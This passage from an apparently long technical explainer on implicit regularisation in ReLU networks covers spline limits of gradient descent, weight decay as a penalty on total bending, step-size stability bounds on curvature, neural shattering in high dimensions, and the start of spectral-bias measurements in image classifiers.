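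Jin and Montúfar start the hidden weights at ordinary size and the output weights at a size that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of units. The output then responds far more strongly to a change in an output weight than to a change in a hidden weight, so gradient descent changes almost only the output weights. The kinks stay at their random starting positions, and training changes only how sharply the function bends at each one. Because the model is linear in its output weights, the argument from the two-weight example applies, and gradient descent reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared changes in the output weights.

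That sum of squares determines the shape of the curve. Suppose the slope has to change by 2 near some point, and the units with kinks there all have |w| = 1. One unit can do this by changing its output weight by 2, which adds 4 to the sum. Ten units with neighbouring kinks can each change by 0.2, which adds 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 in total, and a hundred units can each change by 0.02, which adds 0.04 in total. Gradient descent therefore spreads every bend over many units, as far as the data points allow.

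With very many units, the sum becomes an integral over the range of the data. The trained function g is the one that passes through every example and minimises

∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx

where f₀ is the network's function before training. The weight ζ(x) is the density of kinks near x, multiplied by the average of w² over the units whose kinks lie there. Where kinks are plentiful, ζ is large and curvature is cheap. A real network of n units differs from this ideal curve by an amount of order 1/√n, so halving the gap takes about four times as many units.

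The theorem's result is exact only after a suitable straight line is subtracted from the targets. Straight lines have no curvature and so add nothing to the integral, but a network still has to change its weights to produce one. Jin and Montúfar tested how much this matters with five points that zigzag between 0.5 and 1.5. With the original targets, the trained networks approached the predicted curve at the expected rate. When they added the steep line 10x + 10 to the targets, the gap stopped shrinking beyond 1,280 units but remained small.

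### Why the curve is a cubic spline

If ζ is constant and the network starts as the zero function, the integral reduces to ∫ g″(x)² dx. The curve through the data that minimises it is the natural cubic spline, which statisticians and draughtsmen have long used. To see why, suppose g is the minimiser and add a small wiggle φ that is zero at every data point. The integral can't fall, whether φ is added or subtracted, so ∫ g″φ″ dx = 0. If φ is confined to one gap between samples, integrating by parts twice gives ∫ g⁗φ dx = 0. This holds for every such φ, so the fourth derivative of g is zero in the gap and g is a cubic polynomial there. The cubic pieces meet with equal slopes and curvatures, and the curvature falls to zero at the first and last points.

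The spline through the five points of the bump rises to exactly 1 at x = 0. It is at 0.61 at x = 0.5, where a straight line would be at 0.5, and it dips to about −0.16 between x = 1 and x = 2. The bump therefore keeps its full height, but it is a little wider than the straight-line version and has a shallow trough on either side.

The functions that training on M examples can produce form a family with about M adjustable numbers, however many weights the network has. Jin and Montúfar offer this as a reason why networks with far more weights than examples need not overfit.

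### The starting weights set the price of curvature

The weight ζ depends only on the distribution of the starting weights. If the hidden weights and biases both have a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, ζ(x) is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². Curvature at x = 2 is then penalised 25 times as heavily as at x = 0, so the function bends in the middle of the data and is straighter towards the edges. If the biases instead have variance 0.1, the kinks cluster around zero, and curvature at x = 1 is penalised 121 times as heavily as at x = 0.

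Uniform distributions give a constant ζ if the biases have a wide enough range. PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses uniform distributions by default, and their bias range is wide enough for inputs between −1 and 1. Jin and Montúfar also prove that, within mild limits, a suitable starting distribution can produce any weighting of curvature, so the person who sets up the network decides where the function may bend. The square in the integral, by contrast, comes from gradient descent.

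The integral also measures curvature relative to the initial function f₀, which is consistent with the oscillations that remained in the 2018 staircase experiment when the starting weights were large. Pairing each hidden unit with a copy that has the opposite output weight makes the network start from the zero function.

### The path to the spline

Jin and Montúfar also describe the network before it has finished training. After t steps, its function approximately minimises

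Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (1/ct) ∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx

where c is a constant proportional to the step size. The minimiser is a smoothing spline, a curve that may miss the data in order to bend less. The penalty on bending falls as 1/t, so training relaxes it gradually until the curve passes through every point. The match is only approximate, as in Lucey's comparison of a penalty with early stopping. When Jin and Montúfar plotted both paths for a network of 2,000 units, they were close, and they ended at the same spline.

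For the five-point bump, with ζ constant and a start at zero, the smoothing spline takes these values:

| Penalty on curvature | Value at x = 0 | Value at x = ±1 | Value at x = ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Each row has about ten times as much training as the row above. Early on, the bump is too low and too wide, like the toy storm after one pass of the neighbour filter. Its height recovers with more training.

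High-frequency waves take even longer to learn here than under the k² law that Basri and colleagues measured. A wave with k cycles has curvature proportional to k², so its penalty grows as k⁴, and ten times the frequency takes about 10,000 times as much training. The growth is steeper because the output weights do nearly all the learning here, and their gradients contain the ReLU itself, which is smoother than the step function behind the k² law. That step function appears only in the gradients of the hidden weights. Under another common scaling of the weights, both layers move by comparable amounts, and Jin and Montúfar point out that their derivation then fails. So even within the kernel regime, the exact kind of smoothness depends on the convention used to scale the weights.

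### Networks with a frozen hidden layer

Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, reach a similar result by deliberately freezing the hidden layer. They draw its weights at random and train only the output weights, starting from zero. The network has one input and ReLU activations. The kink positions must have a continuous density on a bounded interval, nonzero inside it, and positive and negative hidden weights must be equally likely.

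The proof has two parts. First, for squared error and infinitely small training steps, running gradient descent forever gives the same network as penalising the squared output weights and letting the strength of the penalty shrink to zero. Second, as the number of units grows, the network with such a penalty converges to a spline, in its slope as well as its values. The second part covers many losses besides squared error.

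The limit is a slightly altered spline. It is the sum of two parts, one from units with positive hidden weights, which is zero far to the left, and one from units with negative hidden weights, which is zero far to the right. If every target is 1, an ordinary spline is a flat line, but the network's function bends into a U-shape outside the data because the network needs nonzero weights to build a constant out of ReLUs. Within the range of the data, Heiss and colleagues expect the limit to differ little from an ordinary spline for the usual starting distributions and for inputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

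They also refine the rule that links training time to penalty strength. They choose the penalty that matches gradient descent exactly on the component of the data that is changing fastest at training time T. Gradient descent has learned a fraction 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of this component by then. The matching penalty is 1/(2T(e − 1)), or about 0.29/T, instead of the usual 1/T.

They trained a network of 4,096 units for 32,768 steps on 16 noisy samples of one full sine wave. They compared the result with the same network under the matching penalty and with the smoothing spline that the theory predicts, and the three curves almost coincided between −1 and 1. This is one small example, but it tests the whole argument, from gradient descent to the spline, at a finite width and training time.

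### Weight decay produces a few sharp kinks

Many practitioners add weight decay, an explicit penalty on squared weights, which also makes functions simpler, but in a different way from implicit regularisation. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023) explains why.

A ReLU unit computes the same function if its input weight w doubles and its output weight v halves. A unit with w = 4 and v = 1 bends the function by 4, and so does a unit with w = v = 2. Half the sum of squared weights is 8.5 for the first unit and 4 for the second. For a given bend, this quantity is smallest when |v| = |w|, and it then equals |v||w|, the size of the bend. Weight decay on both layers therefore penalises the total amount of bending, ∫ |g″(x)| dx.

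Spreading a bend out no longer saves anything. One unit that bends by 2 costs 2, and ten units that bend by 0.2 each also cost 2. Statisticians call a penalty on absolute values L1 and a penalty on squares L2, and the two rank the curves through the five-point bump in opposite order:

| Curve through the five points | L2 cost, ∫ (g″)² | L1 cost, ∫ &#124;g″&#124; |
|---|---|---|
| Natural cubic spline | 13.7 | 6.2 |
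| Straight lines between points | infinite | 4 |

The straight-line curve has slope changes of 1, −2 and 1, whose absolute values sum to 4, and no curve through these points has a smaller total. Its L2 penalty is infinite because all its curvature is concentrated at the three kinks.

The L1 penalty doesn't always pick out one curve. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). If straight lines join them, the slope rises by 1 at x = 1 and by 1 at x = 2, a total change of 2. A curve that stays flat until x = 1.5 and then rises with slope 2 also fits the points and has the same total, but its only corner lies between samples. Parhi and Nowak describe the full set of solutions for networks that also contain an unpenalised straight-line term. Every solution is a mixture of piecewise-linear functions, each with fewer kinks than there are data points.

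Weight decay strong enough to affect the fit also removes detail. Minimising the squared errors plus 0.1 times the total bending lowers the bump's peak from 1 to 0.8 and widens the bump by raising its neighbours from 0 to 0.15, though the corners stay sharp. Experiments in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) compared a weight-decayed two-layer network with trend filtering, a standard statistical method that penalises changes of slope by their absolute size. Stronger weight decay left fewer kinks, and the two methods gave nearly the same curves at every strength.

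These results concern the lowest point of the penalised loss, which gradient descent may not reach. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021), which studies weight decay of vanishing strength, calls it "plausible but by no means obvious" that gradient descent gets there. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 200 ReLUs with large starting weights on four data points. The true function was flat in the middle and rose on both sides, so two kinks were enough to represent it. The network fitted the data within about 450 passes, while its kernel barely changed and its kinks remained scattered. Weight decay then shrank the units until their sizes levelled off near pass 16,000. By pass 80,000 the units had gathered into two tight groups, and the network's function was close to the true one.

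The same network can be in the kernel regime when it first fits the data and much closer to the L1 solution after a hundred times as much training. Weight decay can gather the units around a few kinks, and so can small starting weights without any penalty.

### Detail between samples and detail on them

All these results concern exact fits or the approach to them, so they mainly describe what happens between samples. If a second bump, 0.2 wide, lay between x = 1 and x = 2, none of the five examples would fall on it, so both the spline and the straight lines would leave it out. The preference for low curvature determines only what fills the gap.

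Detail that the samples resolve survives. When a long sine wave is sampled evenly and without noise, four times per cycle, the cubic spline reaches 97 per cent of the wave's true value midway between two samples, and straight lines reach 71 per cent. With eight samples per cycle, the figures are 99.9 and 92 per cent. Both are exact at the samples. A fully trained network that follows the theorem would therefore keep such a wave almost intact, and a blurred result would need another cause, such as training that stopped early.

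The interpolating spline passes through every noisy value, so a fully trained network reproduces the noise and ends up rougher than the true function. It is smooth only in the sense that it is the least curved function passing through those values.

A forecast model's training examples are whole weather maps, and nearly every new map falls between them, so it could matter a great deal which exact fit the network ends up with. But the theorems concern how rapidly the function varies with its input, not how sharp the output map is.

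### Assumptions that real models break

The restriction to one input is the easiest to relax. Jin and Montúfar extend their theorem to several inputs. For suitable starting weights, the trained function is a weighted sum of the cubed distances to the training points, plus a linear function. The penalty on a wave of frequency k grows as k to the power d + 3, where d is the number of inputs, so it rises more steeply with each extra input. Outside the kernel regime, exact answers for many inputs are harder to get. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) fully characterises the outcome of training on high-dimensional data, but only for networks of one or two ReLUs, and finds that this outcome differs fundamentally from the linear case.

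Depth is a more serious obstacle because training only the output layer of a deep network no longer approximates training every layer. The argument relied on that approximation to turn distance in the weights into curvature. If the network is wide enough, gradient descent still finds the exact fit closest to where it started, with distance defined by the kernel, but Jin and Montúfar don't know what that means for the shape of the function. Depth also changes the L1 result. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* (2023) shows that adding purely linear layers before the ReLUs changes the weight decay penalty so that it favours functions that vary mainly along a few directions of the input.

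Width matters because the kinks of a network of practical size can move during training. The theorem's fixed ζ then no longer applies, and the experiment with 200 ReLUs shows how different the final function can be.

The result also depends on the optimiser. The curvature penalty is squared because plain gradient descent minimises the sum of squared weight changes. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, instead minimises the sum of absolute changes, which is no smaller when a bend is spread out. Large models mostly use Adam or similar methods, which the spline theorems don't cover. The theorems also assume steps so small that their size doesn't affect the result, but in practice steps are often large enough to make some exact fits unstable.

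## How a large step size limits curvature

Gradient descent with steps as large as those in practical training cannot settle at some minima that fit every example perfectly. For a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLUs, these include every minimum whose function bends too much in the middle of the data.

### Why gradient descent leaves a sharp minimum

Suppose the weights w are close to a minimum w*. The loss there has approximately the shape of a bowl, and its slope is H(w − w*), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the minimum. One step of gradient descent then gives

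w(t+1) − w* = (I − ηH)(w(t) − w*)

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1 and the weights overshoot by more each time, as they did in the two-weight example with a step size of 0.5. The sharpness is the largest λ, so it can't exceed 2/η at a stable minimum. The limit is 20 for a step size of 0.1 and 4 for a step size of 0.5.

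Random batches can make this limit stricter but can't loosen it. In the bowl approximation, the average position over many runs with random batches moves exactly as it would with the full data. If that average keeps moving away from the minimum, the individual runs can't all stay near it.

At an exact fit, sharpness has a simple link to the neural tangent kernel K. The papers on this subject define the loss as the average of ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the n examples, instead of the sum. When all the errors are zero, its second-derivative matrix is

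H = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

and the nonzero eigenvalues of this matrix are those of K/n. In the kernel regime K is fixed, so the condition only limits the step size. In other networks K differs from one exact fit to the next, and the step size then determines which of them gradient descent can reach.

### From sharpness to the shape of the function

In *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (2021), Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry turned this condition on the weights into a condition on the function. Many settings of the weights give the same function but differ in sharpness, because a larger input weight to a ReLU unit can be offset by a smaller output weight. They therefore looked for the flattest setting that gives each function. If even that is too sharp, gradient descent can't settle on the function with any weights.

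The average gradient gives a lower limit on the sharpness. The largest eigenvalue of H is at least the average of (∇f(xᵢ) · u)² for any unit vector u. If u points along the average gradient, that average is at least the squared length of the average gradient, because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average.

Each part of the network adds to that squared length. The constant that the network adds to its output always has a gradient of 1, so it contributes 1. A hidden unit has an input weight w, an output weight v and a kink at some point x. Suppose it is active on a share q of the examples, whose average distance from the kink is s and whose average position is m. The average gradient with respect to v then has size q|w|s. With respect to w and the unit's bias, the sizes are q|v||m| and q|v|. The sum of their squares is

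q²w²s² + q²v²(1 + m²) ≥ 2q²s√(1 + m²) · |v||w|

since a² + b² is never less than 2ab. The product |v||w| is the size of the unit's bend, so rescaling the two weights can't get the contribution below the right-hand side.

The factor q²s√(1 + m²) depends only on the data and the position of the kink. A unit may be active on either side of its kink, and the smaller of the two possible factors defines the weight g(x). Adding up the units gives a sharpness of at least 1 + 2∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx, where the integral is the sum of all the function's changes of slope, each multiplied by g at its kink. Sharpness can't exceed 2/η at a stable minimum, so

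∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2

This is the main theorem of Mulayoff and colleagues. The integral is a weighted version of the total bending that weight decay penalises. Here the loss has no penalty, and the step size only sets an upper limit on the integral. The formula doesn't include the starting weights or the number of units. At a step size of 2 the limit is zero, and above 2 no exact fit is stable.

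The theorem assumes that no kink falls exactly on a training point, because the loss has no second derivative there. Very smooth exact fits tend to have their kinks on the data points, so the assumption fails where the limit is strictest. A second theorem covers this case by adding a term to the limit. This term is small when the number of units beyond those the kinks require is small relative to the number of examples.

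### Where bending is expensive

The weight g is large in the middle of the data and falls to zero at the outermost points, because a unit with a kink near the edge can be active on only a few nearby examples. The penalty on curvature here depends only on where the examples lie, whereas in the spline theorem of Jin and Montúfar it depended on the distribution of the starting weights.

For data spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is about 0.140 at the centre, 0.020 at x = 0.5 and 0.0002 at x = 0.9. With a step size of 0.5 the ceiling is 1.5, so a function with a single kink can change slope by at most about 11 if the kink is at the centre, and by about 8,700 if it is at x = 0.9. Outside the data g is zero, so stability doesn't limit the function there.

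### How much fine detail the ceiling allows

Mulayoff and colleagues don't apply the bound to waves, but a triangular wave can illustrate how it treats fine detail. Suppose the wave rises and falls in straight lines between −a and a, with period p. Its slope is 4a/p on the way up and −4a/p on the way down, so each corner changes the slope by 8a/p. With two corners per period, the bending per unit of length is 16a/p².

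For evenly spread data between −1 and 1, the integral of g is about 0.073. If the wave is short enough for many corners to fall within the data, the bound becomes 16a/p² × 0.073 ≤ 1/η − 1/2, or

a ≤ 0.86 p² (1/η − 1/2)

Halving the period therefore quarters the largest amplitude that a stable exact fit can have.

| Period p | Cycles across the data | Largest a, η = 0.01 | Largest a, η = 0.1 | Largest a, η = 0.5 |
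|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 21 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 5.3 | 0.51 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.081 | 0.013 |

The positions of the corners matter a little. At a period of 0.5 they change the result by up to about 6 per cent.

Unlike the filter that learning speed produces, the ceiling has no effect on a wave that stays below it, however long training lasts. But all the bends in the function count toward the same ceiling, so a large slow wave leaves less curvature for small fast ones. The ceiling also doesn't rise when the targets get larger. If every target value is ten times as large, the function needs ten times as much bending, and the step size may have to be about a tenth as large to allow it.

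The ceiling on curvature can also remove detail that the samples resolve, which the effect described by the spline theorems cannot do. Suppose a thousand noise-free examples trace a triangular wave with an amplitude of 1 and a period of 0.1. Any exact fit has to bend about as much as the wave, which requires a step size below about 0.0085. With a larger step, gradient descent can't settle on any function that passes through all the points. The theorem covers only exact fits, so it doesn't determine what gradient descent does instead.

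### Tripling the step size near a minimum

Mulayoff and colleagues tested the mechanism by training the same network twice from the same starting weights. Both runs began with the same step size, but the second tripled it close to the minimum. The loss in that run then jumped, and gradient descent moved to a different minimum that also fitted the data. The function learned there was smoother, and its curvature had fallen most where g was large.

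The stability condition explains the jump. If the sharpness at the first minimum was 1.5/η, each step multiplied the distance along the sharpest direction by −0.5 and the weights converged. Tripling the step size changes the factor to 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, so any small remaining distance grows quickly. With the new step size, the weights can settle only at a minimum with a sharpness of at most 2/(3η). Theorems that describe training as a smooth downhill path to the nearest minimum don't predict this move, because the weights had already nearly reached that minimum.

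In another experiment, they trained a network from the same starting point with a range of step sizes. With a very small step, the learned function had large curvature, but less where g is large. With a medium step it was much smoother, and with a large one it was flat in the centre of the data and bent sharply outside the data's range, where g is zero.

### The edge of stability

In the experiments with different step sizes, the sharpness of the final minimum coincided with 2/η, the highest value that the step size allowed, so the limit had a practical effect. Mulayoff and colleagues also computed the sharpness of the flattest implementation of each function, which was close to their theoretical lower limit.

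Researchers call this pattern the edge of stability, after experiments by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues in 2020. At first the sharpness rises as the loss falls, a phase called progressive sharpening. When the sharpness reaches about 2/η, the weights start to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the sharpness hovers near that value. The network has then left both the path that very small steps would have followed and the kernel regime.

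Training recipes often reduce the step size towards the end, which raises the limit on sharpness. But Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, cite experiments by other groups in which the final sharpness still depended mainly on the initial step size. They also report that, for practical batch sizes, the actual limit for training with random batches is often very close to 2/η.

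### The effect of step size on the path

The step size also affects training before the weights come near a minimum. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, compared gradient descent with the continuous path of steepest descent. Over a time η, that path curves as the slope changes, but a gradient step goes straight ahead. To first order in η, gradient descent follows the continuous path of a different loss,

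L(w) + (η/4) |∇L(w)|²

The added term penalises steep regions of the loss surface, so gradient descent takes a shallower route than it otherwise would. A larger step size strengthens this effect.

An example with one weight shows how accurate this approximation is. Let L = ½λw² and ηλ = 0.1, so that one step multiplies w by exactly 0.9. Over the same time, the continuous path of the original loss multiplies w by 0.9048, and the path of the modified loss multiplies it by 0.9003.

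The added term is zero at every minimum, so unlike the tripled step, it can't help the weights escape one, as Barrett and Dherin note. It can only change which minimum the weights reach first. In Barrett and Dherin's simplest example, the model is f(x) = abx with two weights and one data point, and larger steps led to solutions with smaller weights. But every solution has the same product ab, so they all compute the same function. Favouring flat regions can therefore change the weights without making the function any smoother.

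Their experiments with larger networks measured classification accuracy, not smoothness. Five-layer networks trained to classify handwritten digits had smaller loss gradients and better test accuracy when trained with larger steps. Adding the gradient penalty to the loss explicitly raised the test accuracy of an 18-layer image classifier by more than 12 per cent. This supports the idea that the penalty helps, but it does not test implicit regularisation, because the penalty is in the loss.

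### Noisy data and the best step size

With noisy data, an exact fit has to follow every random error, which the ceiling on weighted bending makes difficult. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses n evenly spaced examples whose targets are pure noise of typical size σ. With high probability, every function that passes through all of them has a weighted bending of at least order σn². Gradient descent therefore can't settle on an exact fit unless the step size is as small as order 1/n², however many units the network has.

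Suppose the noise alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 at evenly spaced points from −1 to 1. By the wave formula, an exact fit to 30 points requires a step size below about 0.03, and an exact fit to 300 points requires one below about 0.0003.

Qiao and colleagues also extended the theorem to networks that don't fit the data exactly. The ceiling becomes

1/η − 1/2 + R√(2L)

where L is the remaining training loss and R is the largest absolute value of any input, or 1 if that is greater. The last term is R times the typical size of the remaining error. With inputs between −1 and 1 and a typical error of 0.5, the ceiling rises by 0.5. The formula holds wherever the sharpness is at most 2/η, even if the weights haven't reached a minimum, so it also applies to networks that are still oscillating near the edge of stability.

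They then bounded the distance between the learned function and the true one. In an interval well inside the range of the data, the mean squared error falls at least as fast as n^(−4/5), apart from logarithmic factors. No method can do better in general for functions with limited total bending. In the kernel regime, the worst-case error can't fall faster than n^(−2/3). With a thousand times as much data, the error falls by a factor of about 250 at the first rate and 100 at the second.

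The result requires the network to fit the noisy data at least as well as the true function does. Qiao and colleagues don't prove that gradient descent achieves this, but it did in their experiments. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on 30 samples of a triangular peak of height 1, with noise of size 0.5. With a step size of 0.4, the network learned a simple function with few kinks, while with a step size of 0.01 it followed the noise much more closely. As the step size grew, more of the kinks moved outside the range of the data, where they have no effect on the examples. In one case, a kink moved beyond x = −800.

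The error was a U-shaped function of the step size. Small steps let the network fit the noise, and steps that were too large left it too simple to fit the target. If the true function bends much more than the curvature limit allows, no stable network can approximate it well. Like the best stopping time, the best step size loses some real detail to reduce noise.

### Networks with many inputs

With several inputs, a ReLU unit bends along a crease (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of at a point. Nacson and colleagues extended the theorem to this case. The upper bound is still 1/η − 1/2, and it applies to the sum, over all units, of the size of the bend times a weight that depends on the crease's direction and position. The weight has the same form as g, calculated from the examples' positions along the direction perpendicular to the crease. The result can also be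 stated using the function's Laplacian, the sum of its second derivatives with respect to each input.

In a test of the theorem on 100 random examples with 20 inputs each, gradient descent again ended at the edge of stability, and larger steps gave smoother functions. In a second test, a network with 200 units learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, training on 512 images in random batches of 16. Larger steps again gave smoother functions and improved accuracy on 4,000 other images.

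The ceiling also limits what a network with one hidden layer can represent. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded region, but the approximations may all be unstable. Nacson and colleagues give an example,

p(x) = ReLU(1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|)

With two inputs this is a square pyramid of height 1, surrounded by flat ground. The pyramid's edges end at its corners, but the crease of a single unit extends indefinitely, so a network with one hidden layer must use other units to cancel all the creases outside the pyramid. The weighted bending then grows without limit as the approximation improves, so no fixed step size, however small, allows stable networks of this kind to come arbitrarily close to the pyramid.

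A network with two hidden layers can represent the pyramid exactly. The first layer computes the absolute values of the inputs, and the second subtracts their sum from 1 and sets negative results to zero. Nacson and colleagues showed that gradient descent can converge to this solution with a fixed step size. So the same step size may rule out a sharp shape in one architecture and allow it in another.

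Sufficiently smooth functions don't cause this problem. If the number of inputs d is odd and a function has derivatives up to order d + 1 that are small enough far from the data, there is a fixed step size at which stable networks with one hidden layer can approximate the function as closely as desired.

### Neural shattering

The theorem has the same form when the network has many inputs, but it enforces smoothness much more weakly. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For a crease at a distance t from the centre, the weight is roughly (1 − t)^(d+2). Halfway to the surface, this is 1/8 with one input and about 1/4,000 with ten.

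Most of the examples are in this weakly controlled region. In a ten-dimensional ball, 99.9 per cent of the volume lies more than halfway from the centre to the surface. The number of directions in which a crease can cut off a small cap of the ball also grows exponentially with the dimension. A network can therefore use many units that are each active on only a few examples. The weight contains the square of the share of examples on which a unit is active, so such units hardly raise the sharpness even if their parameters are large. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, because the creases break the data set into small pieces.

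Stability therefore guarantees very little when a network has many inputs. The gap between the error on training data and on new data still shrinks to zero as the number of examples n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where d is the number of inputs. To halve the gap, a network with 10 inputs may need at least 45 times as much data, and one with 20 inputs about 1,450 times as much. For networks trained with weight decay, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) for any d, apart from logarithmic factors, so 16 times as much data is enough.

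Liang and colleagues observed shattering in a network of 2,048 units trained on 512 examples with ten inputs each. The true function was linear, and the noise had a variance of 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, the sharpness oscillated around 2.2, which is 2/η, so the network was at the edge of stability. Each unit was active on at most about 10 per cent of the examples, but the weights stayed large. The learned function's mean squared distance from the true one was about 1.105, roughly the variance of the noise, so the network had memorised the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, all units stayed active, the weights stayed small and the error was about 0.055.

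The two runs differ in step size as well as weight decay, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. But the smaller step probably didn't cause the better result, because by this theory it lets the learned function bend more, which should make it easier to fit noise.

They also measured how quickly the error fell as the number of examples, n, grew from 32 to 512. Without weight decay, this rate dropped quickly as the number of inputs rose from one to five. With five inputs, the error fell roughly as n^(−0.1), so halving it would take about a thousand times as much data. With weight decay, and again a smaller step size, it fell faster than n^(−0.5).

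Larger steps didn't fix this. With five inputs, a larger step size made more units active on only a small part of the data, and the weights of the units that remained active grew, reducing the loss further. In one set of runs, the large step size did worse than the small one. So larger steps give smoother functions with one input, but not always with many. Gradient descent can meet the stability condition by making units rarely active as well as by reducing how much they bend.

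### The shape of the data

An evenly filled ball is an unfavourable case, and most real data have more structure. In a second paper from the same group, *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) concluded that which kinds of data allow shattering depends on how easily a flat cut can separate a few examples from the rest.

The surface of a sphere is the extreme case. A flat cut can separate any single point on it from all the others, so a network can give each example its own unit. They prove that, for any n different points on a sphere with targets of size at most D, a network with at most n units can fit every target exactly with a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For 1,000 examples with targets between −1 and 1, this bound is 1.003, so the solution is stable at every step size up to about 1.99. The bound holds whether the targets come from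 a smooth function or are random numbers, so stability doesn't prevent a network from memorising pure noise on a sphere.

Data that lie near a few lines or planes behave very differently. On a line, only the point where a unit's crease crosses the line matters, so the problem is close to the one-input case. For data in a collection of m-dimensional balls, the gap between training and test error provably shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), even if the space around the balls has many more dimensions. In experiments with data on 20 lines, the error fell at nearly the same rate whether the lines lay in 10 dimensions or 500.

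They compared data on the sphere with data on the 20 lines, both in 50 dimensions, using the same training recipe and noise of variance 1. On the sphere, the network reached a mean squared distance of 1.02 from the true function, so it had learned the noise. Most of its units were active on less than 10 per cent of the examples. On the 20 lines, the distance was 0.07, and many units were active on between 10 and 40 per cent of the examples.

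Handwritten digits lie in between. One experiment trained networks on 30,000 MNIST images and on the same number of random Gaussian inputs, with targets from the same function. The network quickly fitted the noise on the random inputs, but did not fit it on the images for tens of thousands of steps. The errors were larger for images that a hyperplane can easily separate from the rest.

Weather maps have far more inputs than any of these examples, but the laws of physics relate neighbouring values, so the maps aren't random points in a million-dimensional space. These experiments don't show whether the maps are closer to the lines or to the sphere, which would have to be tested. If they are closer to the sphere, a large step size would do little to make a forecast model smooth in its input.

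### Deep networks

The theorems above that limit a function's bending all concern networks with one hidden layer. In deep networks, the same step-size condition can favour certain arrangements of the weights without favouring certain functions. Mulayoff and colleagues point to earlier work on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear activations. In these networks, minima that represent different functions can be equally sharp.

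Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, found a result that applies to nearly all architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. It uses the fact that the first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W₁. The rest of the network depends on x only through the product W₁x, so the gradient with respect to W₁ and the gradient with respect to x contain the same factor. It follows that

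|∇ₓf| ≤ (|W₁| / |x|) · |∇_W₁ f|

where |W₁| is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the output responds weakly to changes in the first-layer weights, it must also respond weakly to changes in the input, unless W₁ is large or x is small.

At an exact fit, the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights equals the sum of the eigenvalues of H. Ma and Ying use this to show that the average over the training examples of the output's squared gradient with respect to the input is at most |W₁|² times that sum, divided by the squared length of the shortest input. A flat minimum therefore limits how steeply the function varies with its input at the training points and, under further assumptions, near them.

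The result is weaker than the one for a single hidden layer in two ways. First, the step size limits the largest eigenvalue, while the bound uses the sum of all of them, which can be up to n times as large for a network with one output. Ma and Ying partly close this gap by showing that random batches further limit the gradients at individual examples. Second, the bound does not stop W₁ from growing, and Nacson and colleagues point out that the norm of the first layer can be large.

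Ma and Ying also measured both gradients in fully connected networks trained on small images of clothing and in VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR10. Networks with small weight gradients also had small input gradients, and larger steps and smaller batches led to smaller values of both. These are correlations across training runs, but the networks are much closer to practical ones than a single layer of ReLUs is. For a forecast model, though, small input gradients don't imply a blurred map.

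## Is it gradient descent, the architecture or the starting weights?

The theorems on learning speed, splines and step size mostly cover small or very wide networks. Even there, the amount of smoothing depended on the activation and the starting weights as well as on gradient descent. Experiments can separate these influences by changing one at a time. This requires measuring how fast a trained network's output varies with its input, which is difficult when the input is a photograph.

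### Measuring function frequency in image classifiers

Images have too many dimensions to compute a Fourier transform over the input space, so Xu and colleagues only split the labels into a slow part and a fast part. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2022) instead used two indirect measurements of standard image classifiers.

One of them adds a wave to the training labels, as Rahaman and colleagues had done with two handwritten digits. A label in CIFAR10 is a list of ten probabilities, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For each image X, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues took a share S away from the correct class and spread it evenly over all ten, where

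S(X) = α(1 + sin(2πf(|X| − m)))

Here |X| is the length of the image treated as a vector, m is the average length, f is the frequency of the wave and α is at most 0.5. When S is 0.5, the correct class has a probability of 0.55 and each of the others has 0.05. A network can reproduce this pattern only if its output changes with |X| as fast as the wave does.

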